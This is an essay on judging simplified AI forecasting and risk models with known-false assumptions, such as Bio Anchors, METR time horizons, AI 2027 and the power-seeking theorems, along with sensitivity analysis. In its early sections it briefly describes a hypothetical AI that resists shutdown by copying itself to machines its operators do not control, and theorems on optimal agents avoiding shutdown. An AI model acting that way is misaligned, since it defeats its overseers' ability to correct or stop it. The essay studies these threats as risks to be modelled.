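# How to evaluate simplified AI risk models whose assumptions are known to be false

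## What are simplified AI risk models, and in what sense are they false?

A simplified AI risk model is a deliberately reduced description of how artificial intelligence might develop or do harm. Some are single equations, some are computer simulations, and some are page-long stories. Researchers and grant-makers use them because nobody can run the real process ahead of time or keep all of it in mind. Modelers leave out most of the world and also include assumptions they know are false.

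An *idealisation* is an assumption that a modeller knows to be false but makes anyway, to keep the model simple or solvable. For example, physics students often ignore air resistance when they calculate how a bowling ball falls. This hardly changes the answer for a bowling ball, but it would ruin the answer for a feather. With AI, it is often unclear how much an idealisation changes the answer.

### Forecasting models and threat models

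A *forecasting model* outputs dates or probabilities for future AI capabilities or events. A *threat model* describes, in words, mathematics or numbers, how AI could cause a particular harm.

A small forecasting model can start from the *time horizon* of an AI system: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed the measure at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The easiest took seconds (pick out the shell script from four file names), while one of the harder ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, took eight hours. They then ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each system's results:

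p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p is the AI's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The S-shaped function σ equals one half at zero, so p is 50% when t equals h, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a system with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

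In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A working month is 167 hours, about 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it would take six and a half more doublings. At the same rate, that would take just under four years, so horizons would reach a working month in early 2029. Kwa and colleagues' own extrapolation ranged from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

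Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher cited in the Alignment Forum's *Threat Models (AI)*, wants a threat model to combine a development model of how people arrive at artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything a person can) with a risk model of how that leads to catastrophe. For example, suppose a company trains an AI to keep its servers running and rewards it for every hour without an outage. The AI learns that being switched off reduces its reward, so it copies itself to machines that its operators do not control. This story leaves out competitors, regulators, and any engineer who notices.

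Security specialists often use the term more narrowly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reserves "threat modeling" for cases that usually involve an adversary who means to do harm, such as a cyber criminal. Under that definition, the server story would count as risk modelling in general.

### Five models and their known falsehoods

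**Bio Anchors.** In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She then asked when somebody could afford that much. For the calculation, she assumed that one large trained model, copied everywhere, would have this impact. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), she called this a proxy and said she was not claiming that the future would "definitely look like that". Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, says more bluntly that the report "acts as if" developers will build AI in a particular way, and that they almost certainly won't. He thinks Cotra mostly agrees.

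**The AI 2027 timelines model.** AI 2027 is a scenario of very fast AI progress, published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied its dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding job the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends the time-horizon trend. Another starts from a set of AI research tasks and adds up the months needed to get from those tasks to real work. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the number of human researchers to grow more slowly from about 2028 and, "for simplicity", represented this gradual change in hiring as a flat halving of human-driven progress.

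Its successor, the AI Futures Project's **AI Futures Model** (December 2025), covers the whole stretch from automated coding to superintelligence. In it, time horizons grow with *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If developers use four times the computing power, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each operation, effective compute rises twelvefold. Cotra had used the same measure. The model also assumes that progress in training data stays in fixed proportion to progress in algorithms. Lifland, one of its builders, writes that in practice data could slow progress either more or less than this assumption implies.

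In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved power-seeking theorems about Markov decision processes, which are mathematical worlds made of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the core idea more plainly as the claim that if one region of such a world contains a copy of another, moving into the larger region tends to be optimal.

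A toy case shows why. Suppose a machine can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. Across all the ways of assigning the four rewards, being switched off gets the highest reward in a quarter of them, so the best plan avoids it in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues had proved a lower bound of one half for a toy world in the original paper, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised it to three quarters.

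The idealisation is the optimal agent, which always makes the best choice available to it. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. Its next chapter extends the theory to "learned, real-world policies", which would be unnecessary if those policies were always optimal.

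**Multi-step risk estimates.** An analyst breaks a catastrophe into a chain of steps, gives each a probability, and multiplies them. In the server story, suppose there is a 50% chance that a company hands over that much control, a 20% chance that the AI comes to resist shutdown, and a 10% chance that it gets away with it. These invented figures give an overall risk of 1%. The multiplication is right only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, or if the steps are independent. Independence is hard to believe when one cause, such as a careless developer, could make every step more likely. Three steps at 20% each have a 0.8% chance of all happening if they are independent, but a 20% chance if they always happen together. Touzet and colleagues find that published work tends to overlook such dependencies. They ask analysts to handle them "as best as possible", which implies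 that nobody will get them all right.

### Leaving out, assuming falsely, not knowing

Complaints about these models often conflate omissions, idealisations (assumptions known to be false), and uncertain parameter values. The AI Futures Model has a clear example of each. It leaves out AI automating the design and production of computer hardware. Its fixed link between data and algorithms is an idealisation. Its builders say that only some of the parameter values rest on data, while "the rest are intuitive guesses".

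These three problems call for different responses. For an omission, one can work out which way the missing factor would shift the answer and adjust it by hand. Lifland did this with his own results, lengthening his timelines mainly to account for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages, and shortening his estimate of the period afterwards partly because the model left out hardware automation. An idealisation requires rebuilding the model with a more realistic assumption, while an uncertain number needs a range.

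Omission and idealisation are harder to distinguish in a simulation than in a story. A story can leave out chip factories without implying anything about their effect, but a simulation with no term for automated chip factories gives the same date as it would if their effect were exactly zero. Cotra's calculation, which focuses on computation, similarly sets the delay from a shortage of data or training environments at zero, though she told Filan that such a shortage might delay transformative AI even after the computation became affordable.

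Some assumptions look like idealisations but are conditions that narrow the question being asked. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, forecast the arrival of superhuman coders assuming no pandemic, nuclear war or government-imposed slowdown. They weren't claiming that these events can't happen, so a reader who wants a forecast without those conditions has to account for the probability of each event.

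Some false assumptions are plain mistakes, unlike idealisations, which modellers choose deliberately. For example, the AI Futures Project later reported that the AI 2027 model had treated software progress as never getting harder to achieve, and that its builders "didn't realize this implicit assumption".

### Parameters, structure and simulation

A *parameter* is a number fed into a model, such as the yearly growth of computing power. A *structural assumption* is a choice about the model's form, such as which curve it fits or in what order events can happen. Cotra's formula for the computation needed in training has plenty of both:

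training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the amount of arithmetic the AI performs per "subjective second", the time the AI takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of adjustable weights in its network, and K and α determine how the required training data grows with P. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the AI has helped or hurt. This is different from METR's time horizon. According to the research organisation Epoch AI's summary of the report, H could be anywhere from one subjective second to a billion.

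All five letters in the formula are parameters. The formula also makes structural assumptions, including that these parameters multiply and that data needs scale as a power of network size. Trying every value of H from one to a billion would not produce a formula in which network size no longer matters.

Changing one parameter can change a forecast considerably. The AI Futures Project noted in December 2025 that time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. Using a doubling time of four months instead of seven in the one-line forecast from o3 moves the predicted date from early 2029 to mid-2027.

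Changing a model's structure can shift its forecast as much as changing its numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about one and a half working months, which is ten doublings away. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the ten take 45 months. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, they take about 29 months. Lifland gave each of these two curves a 45% chance and left 10% for a trend that slows down.

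Nobody knows the right numbers, so modellers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, which produces many answers instead of one. They give each parameter a range of values, some more likely than others. For the doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic were 80% confident of a value between 2.5 and 9 months. The computer draws one value from each range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats the process many times. One run might draw a doubling time of three months and a need for eight doublings, which gives 24 months. The next might draw eight months and twelve doublings, which gives 96. Lifland used 5,000 runs to measure the effect of each later change to the model. Half of the simulated dates fall before the median, and the middle 80% make up the interval that forecasters usually publish.

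A simulation can also draw its structure at random, as Lifland and Jurkovic's does when it picks a curve, but it can only pick from curves that somebody wrote down. The spread of results therefore reflects the modellers' doubts about what is in the model, but not about the model itself. Lifland and Jurkovic widened their final forecasts to allow for factors outside the model.

### "All models are wrong"

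People usually defend such work by quoting the statistician George Box, who wrote in a 1976 paper that all models are wrong and argued that simple ones could still teach something. The familiar longer version, "Essentially, all models are wrong, but some are useful," comes from a 1987 book he wrote with Norman Draper.

The saying "all models are wrong, but some are useful" is a fair reply to anyone who would reject Bio Anchors merely because it contains a falsehood. It doesn't help much in choosing between two models, because its first half is true of every model. Modellers can also use it to dismiss good objections as easily as bad ones. The second half offers usefulness as a standard, but doesn't specify what the model should be useful for or how anyone would know. The statistician David Cox complained in 1995 that the remark was unhelpful because models are meant to simplify.

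Counting the false assumptions doesn't help either. The AI Futures Model has far more parts than the one-line forecast from o3, and so more places to go wrong, but its builders added those parts because the simple extrapolation missed too much. Asking which model is less wrong doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which errors matter. Turner's perfect agent is further from any real machine than Lifland's guess at a doubling time is from the true value, but the two are used to answer different questions.

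A forecast in which time horizons double every seven months and one in which they double every seven years are both false, but nobody would take them equally seriously. If being false does not disqualify a model, we need another basis for rejecting one.

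## What can a model with false assumptions be good for?

Economists have debated the usefulness of models with false assumptions for longer than AI forecasters have, because textbook economics assumes that people calculate perfectly and markets have no friction. Milton Friedman defended such theories in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to predict, rather than by how realistic its assumptions are.

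### Judging a model by its predictions alone

Friedman's best-known example, reprinted on the economics website Evonomics, is the expert billiard player. We can predict his shots by assuming that he measures the angles, solves the equations of motion and hits the ball accordingly. No player does this, but the predictions work because anyone who couldn't get much the same results another way wouldn't be an expert. By the same reasoning, nobody should object to a forecast that assumes AI companies spend every dollar optimally, as long as its predictions are accurate.

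Friedman also thought that critics could always demand more realism. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes. Economists leave eye colour out because it makes no difference to the price, and he thought they could know this only by comparing predictions made with and without it.

Friedman didn't think a useful false assumption works everywhere. He expected economists to predict the effect of a cigarette tax fairly well by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors selling identical cigarettes. Under the price controls of the Second World War, the same assumption would have misled them, since it implied that output would fall, and output rose. Friedman added that people would "doubtless" have seen this failure coming. It is hard to see how they could have done so by testing predictions alone, because there were no wartime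 sales figures yet. They would have needed to know something about the firms, such as how badly each wanted to protect its brand and market share. Friedman did accept assumptions as indirect evidence where a direct test was not yet possible, but his example suggests that people also need to examine them to judge where a model will fail.

*Why Look Under the Hood?* (Hausman 2012, first published in 1992) compares Friedman's rule to buying a used car after a test drive and refusing to look under the hood. Even if a good car is simply one that drives well, a half-hour test drive doesn't cover everything the car will ever do. A mechanic who finds a worn belt learns something about next month's trip that the drive didn't show. Likewise, economists could ignore a theory's assumptions if they had already checked all its predictions, but then they would no longer need its forecasts. Until then, they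 need to inspect the assumptions to judge whether the theory's past success will carry over to new conditions.

Evaluating an assumption starts with working out what the modeller meant by it. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, argues that Friedman's position comes from failing to distinguish negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions. Suppose an analyst writes "assume that developers never run short of training data". As a negligibility assumption, this means that a shortage would hardly change the forecast, which can be true even if shortages are common. As a domain assumption, it limits the forecast to worlds without a shortage, so a shortage would make the forecast irrelevant but would not refute it. As a heuristic assumption, it keeps the early work simple, and the analyst intends to add shortages later.

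The wording is the same in all three cases, so a critic has to ask which one is meant. Given what Cotra told Filan, the zero delay for data shortages in Bio Anchors makes more sense as a first step than as a claim that shortages hardly matter. Forecasters should also specify which kind of assumption they are making before the results come in. Otherwise, someone whose predicted date has passed can relabel a failed negligibility assumption as a domain assumption and say that the forecast never applied.

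### What a model can teach when its predictions fail

Some well-regarded models make predictions that anyone can see are wrong. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, takes the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market as an example. Each seller knows the quality of their own car, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Akerlof measured quality in money, spread it evenly from zero upwards, and assumed that any car is worth half as much again to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of p/2. To a buyer it is worth

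1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

which is less than the price. This is true at every price within the range of qualities, so nobody sells a car, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

The prediction that trade collapses is false, since dealers sell used cars every day. Akerlof wanted to explain a less extreme fact, that nearly new cars sell for so much less than new ones. He also worked out the case where sellers know as little as buyers and everything else is the same, and found that trade goes ahead. So the gap in knowledge causes the collapse, at least in the model. Sugden thinks Akerlof discovered something true about real markets, and most economists agree.

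Akerlof proved his result only for an imaginary market, so deduction alone can't show that it holds in real ones. Sugden argues that applying it to real markets takes an inductive leap, like expecting segregated housing in Cleveland after seeing it in Baltimore and Detroit. We can make the leap with more confidence if the imaginary world is credible, meaning that it could exist given what we know about how causes work. He compares this to a realistic novel, whose events need not have happened but whose characters must not act out of character. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation passes this test because most people recognise its citizens' motive for moving, even though the citizens are coins on an eight-by-eight grid. Under one of its rules, a coin moves if fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sugden ran the model on a computer and confirmed that even such mild preferences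 tend to produce sharply divided neighbourhoods.

The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues require the same kind of leap. They are proven for toy worlds, but whether they apply to a real AI depends on how closely trained systems resemble perfect planners, and on whether training selects goals in anything like the way the theorems count them. Akerlof and Schelling could also match the effects in their models to effects that already existed in the world, cheap nearly new cars and segregated cities. No AI has taken over the world, so someone modelling a takeover has to argue from the causes alone. Sugden admits that he can offer only a few criteria for credibility, and they rely on experience of how people behave, which is a weaker guide to machines that nobody has built.

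Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, lists twelve uses for false models, and several of them depend on the model being wrong. One of his cases comes from early genetics. Paired chromosomes swap segments, and the further apart two genes lie, the more often a swap separates them. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant used these separation rates as distances to map genes on a fruit fly chromosome. If gene B lies between A and C, the rates for A–B and B–C should add up to the rate for A–C. Over short distances they did, but over longer ones the A–C rate fell short. The explanation was that two swaps between A and C put them back together, so that geneticists counted no swap at all. J. B. S. Haldane later worked out how large the shortfall should be if swaps happen at random:

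R = ½(1 − e^(−2D))

D is the true map distance and R is the separation rate that geneticists observe. A distance of 0.1 gives a rate of 9.1%, but a distance of 0.2 gives 16.5% rather than double the first rate, 18.1%. Sturtevant had also noticed that double swaps were rarer than expected by chance, and inferred that one swap hinders another nearby. The simple additive model was false, but he learned about both effects by measuring how far the flies departed from it.

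This works only if the modeller can trace an error to a particular assumption. Caamaño Alegre, in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, points out that scientists can't test a law without adding further assumptions, so when a prediction fails, any of those assumptions may be at fault. Some philosophers have concluded that a theory passes or fails only as a whole. Wimsatt replies that car mechanics and electrical engineers find faults in single parts every day.

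Finding out why a forecast failed is easier when the model has fewer parts. The one-line forecast from o3 assumed that time horizons double every seven months. If they double every four instead, the analyst knows which number was wrong and can look for the cause. If a large simulation misses by two years, the error could be in any of dozens of places, and two errors may have partly cancelled out. So a crude model can be better to learn from, even when the elaborate one is more accurate.

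### Adequate for what?

Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that we can test whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, but that it usually makes no sense to try to confirm the model itself, since everyone knows from the start that it is false. She calls a model adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. A model can also be adequate in a single instance, if that one use succeeds. If someone predicts the right year for the superhuman coder because two large errors cancelled out, their model was adequate in that instance, but this is no reason to trust their next forecast.

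On this view, a model's adequacy depends on more than how closely it resembles the world. Accurate equations can fail to explain anything if they are too complicated for their users. An idealisation that is harmless with good input data can magnify errors in rough data. Parker describes a study of flood protection in the Rhine delta in which modellers had to compare many policies within a five-year programme. A more detailed model would have been worse for them if it ran too slowly to make those comparisons in time.

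The same model can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave less weight to some models, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

One objection is that evaluators may never find out whether a model is adequate for their purpose. The philosopher Joel Katzav raised this about long-range climate projections, and suggested asking only whether the models reveal real possibilities. Parker answers that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one, so evaluators can fall back on it. AI forecasters can do the same. A model too unreliable to predict when a superhuman coder will arrive might still give good reason to think that arrival in five years is possible. But forecasters should say openly that they are claiming only a possibility,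 because readers will go on quoting the date.

Another difficulty is that the people who build a model often don't control what others use it for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research and finds that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard when different people produce and use the data. The same thing can happen with forecasts. Karnofsky says that Bio Anchors is for bounding timelines rather than pinpointing them, but a reader can still plan a career around its median year. I would count this against the reader's use of the model, not against Parker's standard.

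Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that no single model can serve every purpose, because biologists cannot maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Even if someone solved the equations, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything to a person. Modellers therefore give something up. Levins preferred to give up precision, predicting the direction of a change but not its size.

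AI risk models fit this pattern fairly well. METR's curve is precise and stays close to measured performance, but it covers mostly software tasks. The power-seeking theorems are general and exact, but their agents are unrealistic. The story of the AI that copies itself to protect its servers could apply to many companies and involves recognisable motives, but it contains no numbers.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models don't have to trade off generality, realism and precision. In the time-horizon forecasts, for example, the curve with ever-shorter doublings has one more parameter than the curve with equal ones. Setting that parameter to zero gives the simpler curve, so the longer formula is more general. It is also more realistic if progress is speeding up, and once the parameter has a value, it gives an equally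 exact date. Levins replied that he had been describing the work of building models, and that his critics had turned this into a classification of finished ones. I think both sides are right about their own question. Adding the parameter doesn't make the formula less general, realistic or precise, but someone has to estimate its value from a handful of data points.

### Which false assumptions matter for which purpose

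For AI models, the main purposes and the errors that matter for them look roughly like this:

| Purpose | Harmless false assumptions | Fatal false assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a date | Errors smaller than the margin the reader can accept, or errors that cancel and will go on cancelling | Anything that pushes the date in one direction, or that held in the past but will stop holding before the predicted date |
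| Showing that an outcome is possible | Invented quantities and missing details, if the outcome could still happen after someone corrects them | A false step that the outcome depends on, such as an AI copying itself to machines it could never reach |
| Finding which factor matters | Errors that shift every result by about the same amount | Leaving the factor out or holding it fixed, which hides its effect |
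| Exposing one's reasoning | Rough guesses that the author labels as guesses | An assumption that the author hasn't noticed, or a model too tangled for readers to follow |
| Preparing a decision | Errors that leave the same option looking best | Errors that make a worse option look best |

Consider a forecast that ignores how long it takes to train an AI. Suppose that the largest training run today uses one unit of computation, that transformative AI needs 1,000 units, and that the largest run grows fourfold each year. (All of these figures are invented.) If training were instantaneous, the wait would be

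ln 1000 / ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years

With twofold growth, the answer would be about 10 years. If training actually takes six months, the two answers become 5.5 and 10.5 years, but the gap is still five years. The false assumption that training takes no time therefore doesn't change the conclusion that compute growth matters.

It does make the date half a year too early, whatever the growth rate. A Monte Carlo simulation won't remove that error, since every run contains it.

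The bias could also be larger than six months. The computation in a training run is the speed of the machines multiplied by the time they run, so developers may have achieved part of the fourfold growth by training for longer. Say that longer runs contributed a factor of 1.25 a year and faster or more numerous chips a factor of 3.2. Developers can't keep lengthening their runs forever, because a rival who starts later on better chips would eventually finish first. If they stop at six months, growth falls to 3.2-fold and the wait becomes

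ln 1000 / ln 3.2 + 0.5 ≈ 6.4 years

The corrected forecast is almost a year and a half later than the original. Whether that matters depends on the decision. A funder choosing between a two-year project and a twenty-year one can probably ignore the difference, but it matters to a legislator whose safety law takes effect in six years, because the AI arrives before the law in the original forecast and after it in the corrected one. The original model can't be used to find out whether the length of training runs matters, because it has no term for it.

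### Forecasting conditions that nobody has seen

Hausman's point matters least when the future resembles the past. Parker gives the example of a storm-surge model that the US National Hurricane Center uses for ordinary forecasting in a climate like today's. If the model has worked for many past storms of the same kind, forecasters have good reason to trust it for the next one without examining every equation.

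Forecasts of advanced AI are much harder to test. The time-horizon trend from 2019 to early 2025 comes from years in which people did nearly all AI research, but a forecast that runs to the superhuman coder and beyond covers years in which AI does much of that work. Two models could fit the old data equally well even if automated research speeds up progress enormously in one and other bottlenecks hold it back in the other. Under Friedman's rule, they are tied until the results are in, which is too late for anyone who wanted to prepare. Until then, we can choose between them only by judging their assumptions about research.

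Indirect tests help somewhat. Parker notes that scientists don't want to wait for a reactor breach to find out whether their model of how radioactive material drifts works, so they can test it on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, a good result only weakly supports using the model for the reactor. An AI forecaster could similarly check a model against the speedup programmers got from earlier coding tools. But those tools help with only part of the job, so they may be a poor guide to a system that does all of it.

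That leaves inspecting the model's assumptions, which is harder than inspecting a used car. Hausman's mechanic has seen many worn belts and knows what happens when one breaks, but nobody has seen fully automated AI research succeed or fail. Inspection can still catch assumptions that were harmless in the past but won't be in the conditions being forecast. For example, a model might leave out the time that training runs take. If capabilities double every seven months, a six-month run takes less than one doubling, so the omission changes little. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same run would last six doublings, and the omission could make the model badly wrong about how fast progress can go.

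## How much does the answer depend on uncertain numbers?

Anyone who builds a forecasting model has to guess some of its parameters. *Sensitivity analysis* means measuring how much the output changes when the parameters change, so that the builder can see which guesses need more research and which hardly matter.

### Changing one number at a time

The simplest method is to change one parameter, leave the rest at their best guesses and run the model again. The invented forecast used earlier had a 1,000-fold gap between today's largest training run and transformative AI, and fourfold growth a year, which gave a wait of about 5.0 years. Raising growth by 10% shortens the wait by about four months, while raising the gap by 10% lengthens it by less than one month. On this test, growth matters almost five times as much as the gap.

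But nobody knows the gap to within 10%. If it could be anything from 100 to 10,000, the wait could be anything from 3.3 to 6.6 years. Varying growth from threefold to fivefold a year gives a narrower range, 4.3 to 6.3 years, so the gap adds more uncertainty than the growth rate does. Changing each number by the same percentage shows how sensitive the formula is to each one, but to find out what makes the forecast uncertain, an analyst has to vary each number across its plausible range.

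Even with sensible ranges, this is still a *local* analysis, because it varies one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses. It can therefore miss parameters that matter only in combination. Suppose an AI company needs both chips and electricity for its large training runs. Next year it will have enough chips for one or two runs, and enough power for one or two. If an analyst starts with enough of each for one run and adds only chips, the company can still do only one run, because it lacks power for a second. Adding only power also leaves it with one run. The analyst might conclude that neither input matters, although increasing both would allow two runs.

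Andrea Saltelli, a leading researcher on sensitivity analysis, has long campaigned against testing models by changing one number at a time. In 2010 he and Paola Annoni gave a geometric argument against it. If each uncertain parameter is a direction in space, all the possible combinations fill a cube. The one-at-a-time runs lie on straight lines through the centre, so they never leave the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With two parameters, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With ten, it fills about 0.25% of the cube, and the analyst learns nothing about the corners, where several guesses are badly wrong together.

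### Dividing up the variance

A *global* sensitivity analysis moves all the parameters at once, each across its whole range. The best-known version comes from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, and Saltelli did much to develop and spread it. It divides up the variance of the output, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order Sobol index of a parameter is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

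Y is the output and X_i is the parameter. E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i is fixed at one value and everything else varies. Each value that X_i could take gives one such average. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance of Y. It is also the share of the variance that learning the true value of X_i would remove, on average, so it is a useful guide to what to research next.

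In the chip example, suppose all four combinations are equally likely. Three of them give one run and the fourth gives two, so the variance of the output is 3/16. With chips for only one run, the average output is 1. With chips for two, it is 1.5, because there is enough power for the second run only half the time. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, so the first-order index for chips is one third. The index for power is also one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between chips and power.

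Analysts account for interactions with a second number, the total-order index. Sustainable Solutions Lab's *Sensitivity Analysis* defines it as the share of the variance due to an input, including all its interactions with other inputs. Chips have a total-order index of two thirds, twice their first-order index, and a gap like that indicates an interaction. If a parameter's total-order index is close to zero, the modeller can set the parameter anywhere in its range.

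The standard version of these indices assumes that the inputs are independent. Variance is an awkward measure for timelines, because a few runs in which AI arrives in the year 3000 can account for most of it. Every index also depends on the ranges the analyst chose for the inputs.

Many forecasters skip this step and publish only the spread of dates from a Monte Carlo simulation. The same spread can have different causes. Two models might both give an interval of 2030 to 2050, one because nobody knows how much computation transformative AI needs, and the other because nobody knows how fast algorithms improve. A funder who wanted a narrower interval would have to pay for different research in each case, and could not tell from the interval alone which research to fund.

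### How Bio Anchors arrives at a date

Cotra's Bio Anchors report is an example of putting the uncertainty in the wrong place. She started with the computation needed to train transformative AI using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew the figure, so she used several comparisons from biology, the "anchors". The lowest was the computation that one human brain performs while growing up. The highest was all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution, about 10^41 operations, nearly all of them by nematode worms. The anchors in between assumed a network that does about as much computing as a brain, trained with a short, medium or long effective horizon length. According to Epoch AI's summary, she spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low.

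She then projected the price of computation, how much developers would spend on a training run, and the efficiency of algorithms. In her model, the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that somebody can afford the required computation by then. The resulting probabilities were 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

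In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that added feedback, so that progress speeds up as AI that can do part of a researcher's job helps to build the next AI. Its central parameter is how many times more effective compute an AI needs to do every cognitive task than to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson's central estimate was about 10,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected AI to go from doing 20% of human jobs to doing all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. It also reports that the feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

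### One bad growth rate

By 2025 Epoch AI had measured several of the trends that Cotra and Davidson had to guess. John Crox compared Davidson's model with those measurements, and Alexander applied most of the comparison to Bio Anchors in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). Both modellers had been close on spending and on the price of computation. They had ignored the fact that training runs were getting longer, which caused a small error. The larger error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 1.3-fold a year when the measured rate was about 3.0-fold. As a result, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had projected.

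Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. At a constant growth rate g, the wait is

T = 12 / log₁₀ g

The 3.6-fold total implies that Cotra had physical computation growing about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3). By coincidence, its measured growth was also 3.6-fold. Correcting one input at a time gives:

| Inputs | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Wait |
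|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Bio Anchors | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21.6 years |
| Compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 17.9 years |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13.1 years |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 11.7 years |

Algorithms account for most of the error. The two corrections save about 12 years in total when made separately but only about 10 when made together, because a given increase in growth saves less time when growth is already fast. Ignoring this interaction and adding the separate results would overstate the time saved by about two years.

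This is cruder than Cotra's own calculation. Counting 21.6 years from 2020 gives about 2042, whereas she arrived at 2052 because she expected the trends to level off eventually. The simple version still shows why an error in the growth rate can change the answer so much. That error compounds every year, whereas an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement shifts the date by a fixed 1.8 years at Cotra's growth rate.

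Cotra's low figure came mainly from a 2020 paper in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown compared image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, the 2012 network, to reach the same accuracy. The computation needed had therefore halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three years, partly because researchers had been working directly on that narrow benchmark and nobody could do the same for transformative AI. In the simple calculation, her adjustment accounts for 3.6 years of the error. Using the paper's own figure would still have left the forecast about six years too long.

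According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, with most of the simple improvements already made. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, quotes three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on.

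### Did the anchors matter?

Most critics had objected to the anchors, especially the nematodes. Alexander concludes that the anchors made little difference because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Someone who keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gets almost the same dates. Critics have replied that when a method produces such strange extremes, there is little reason to trust its middle estimates, even if the extremes cancel.

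The weights cancel out, so the result hardly depends on them, but judging by Crox's own numbers, it seems to depend a great deal on the size of the requirement. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's figures. In Crox's calculation, though, the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations, because he estimated that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That cut alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. His figure of 2030 is the mean over his scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035.

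The growth rates explain about half of the revision. The rest comes from correcting a requirement that had been nearly four orders of magnitude too high. Crox's estimate of 2.5% is much less certain than Epoch's measurements, and he says it is hard to ground in data. But if he is even roughly right, the critics picked an input that mattered to the result.

Crox's growth rates also differ from those in Alexander's table. He puts the growth of effective compute at about 2.5-fold a year under Davidson's original settings and about 12-fold in reality. At those rates, twelve orders of magnitude of growth would take 30 years and 11 years respectively. The two accounts therefore give similar corrected waits but differ on how wrong the original was.

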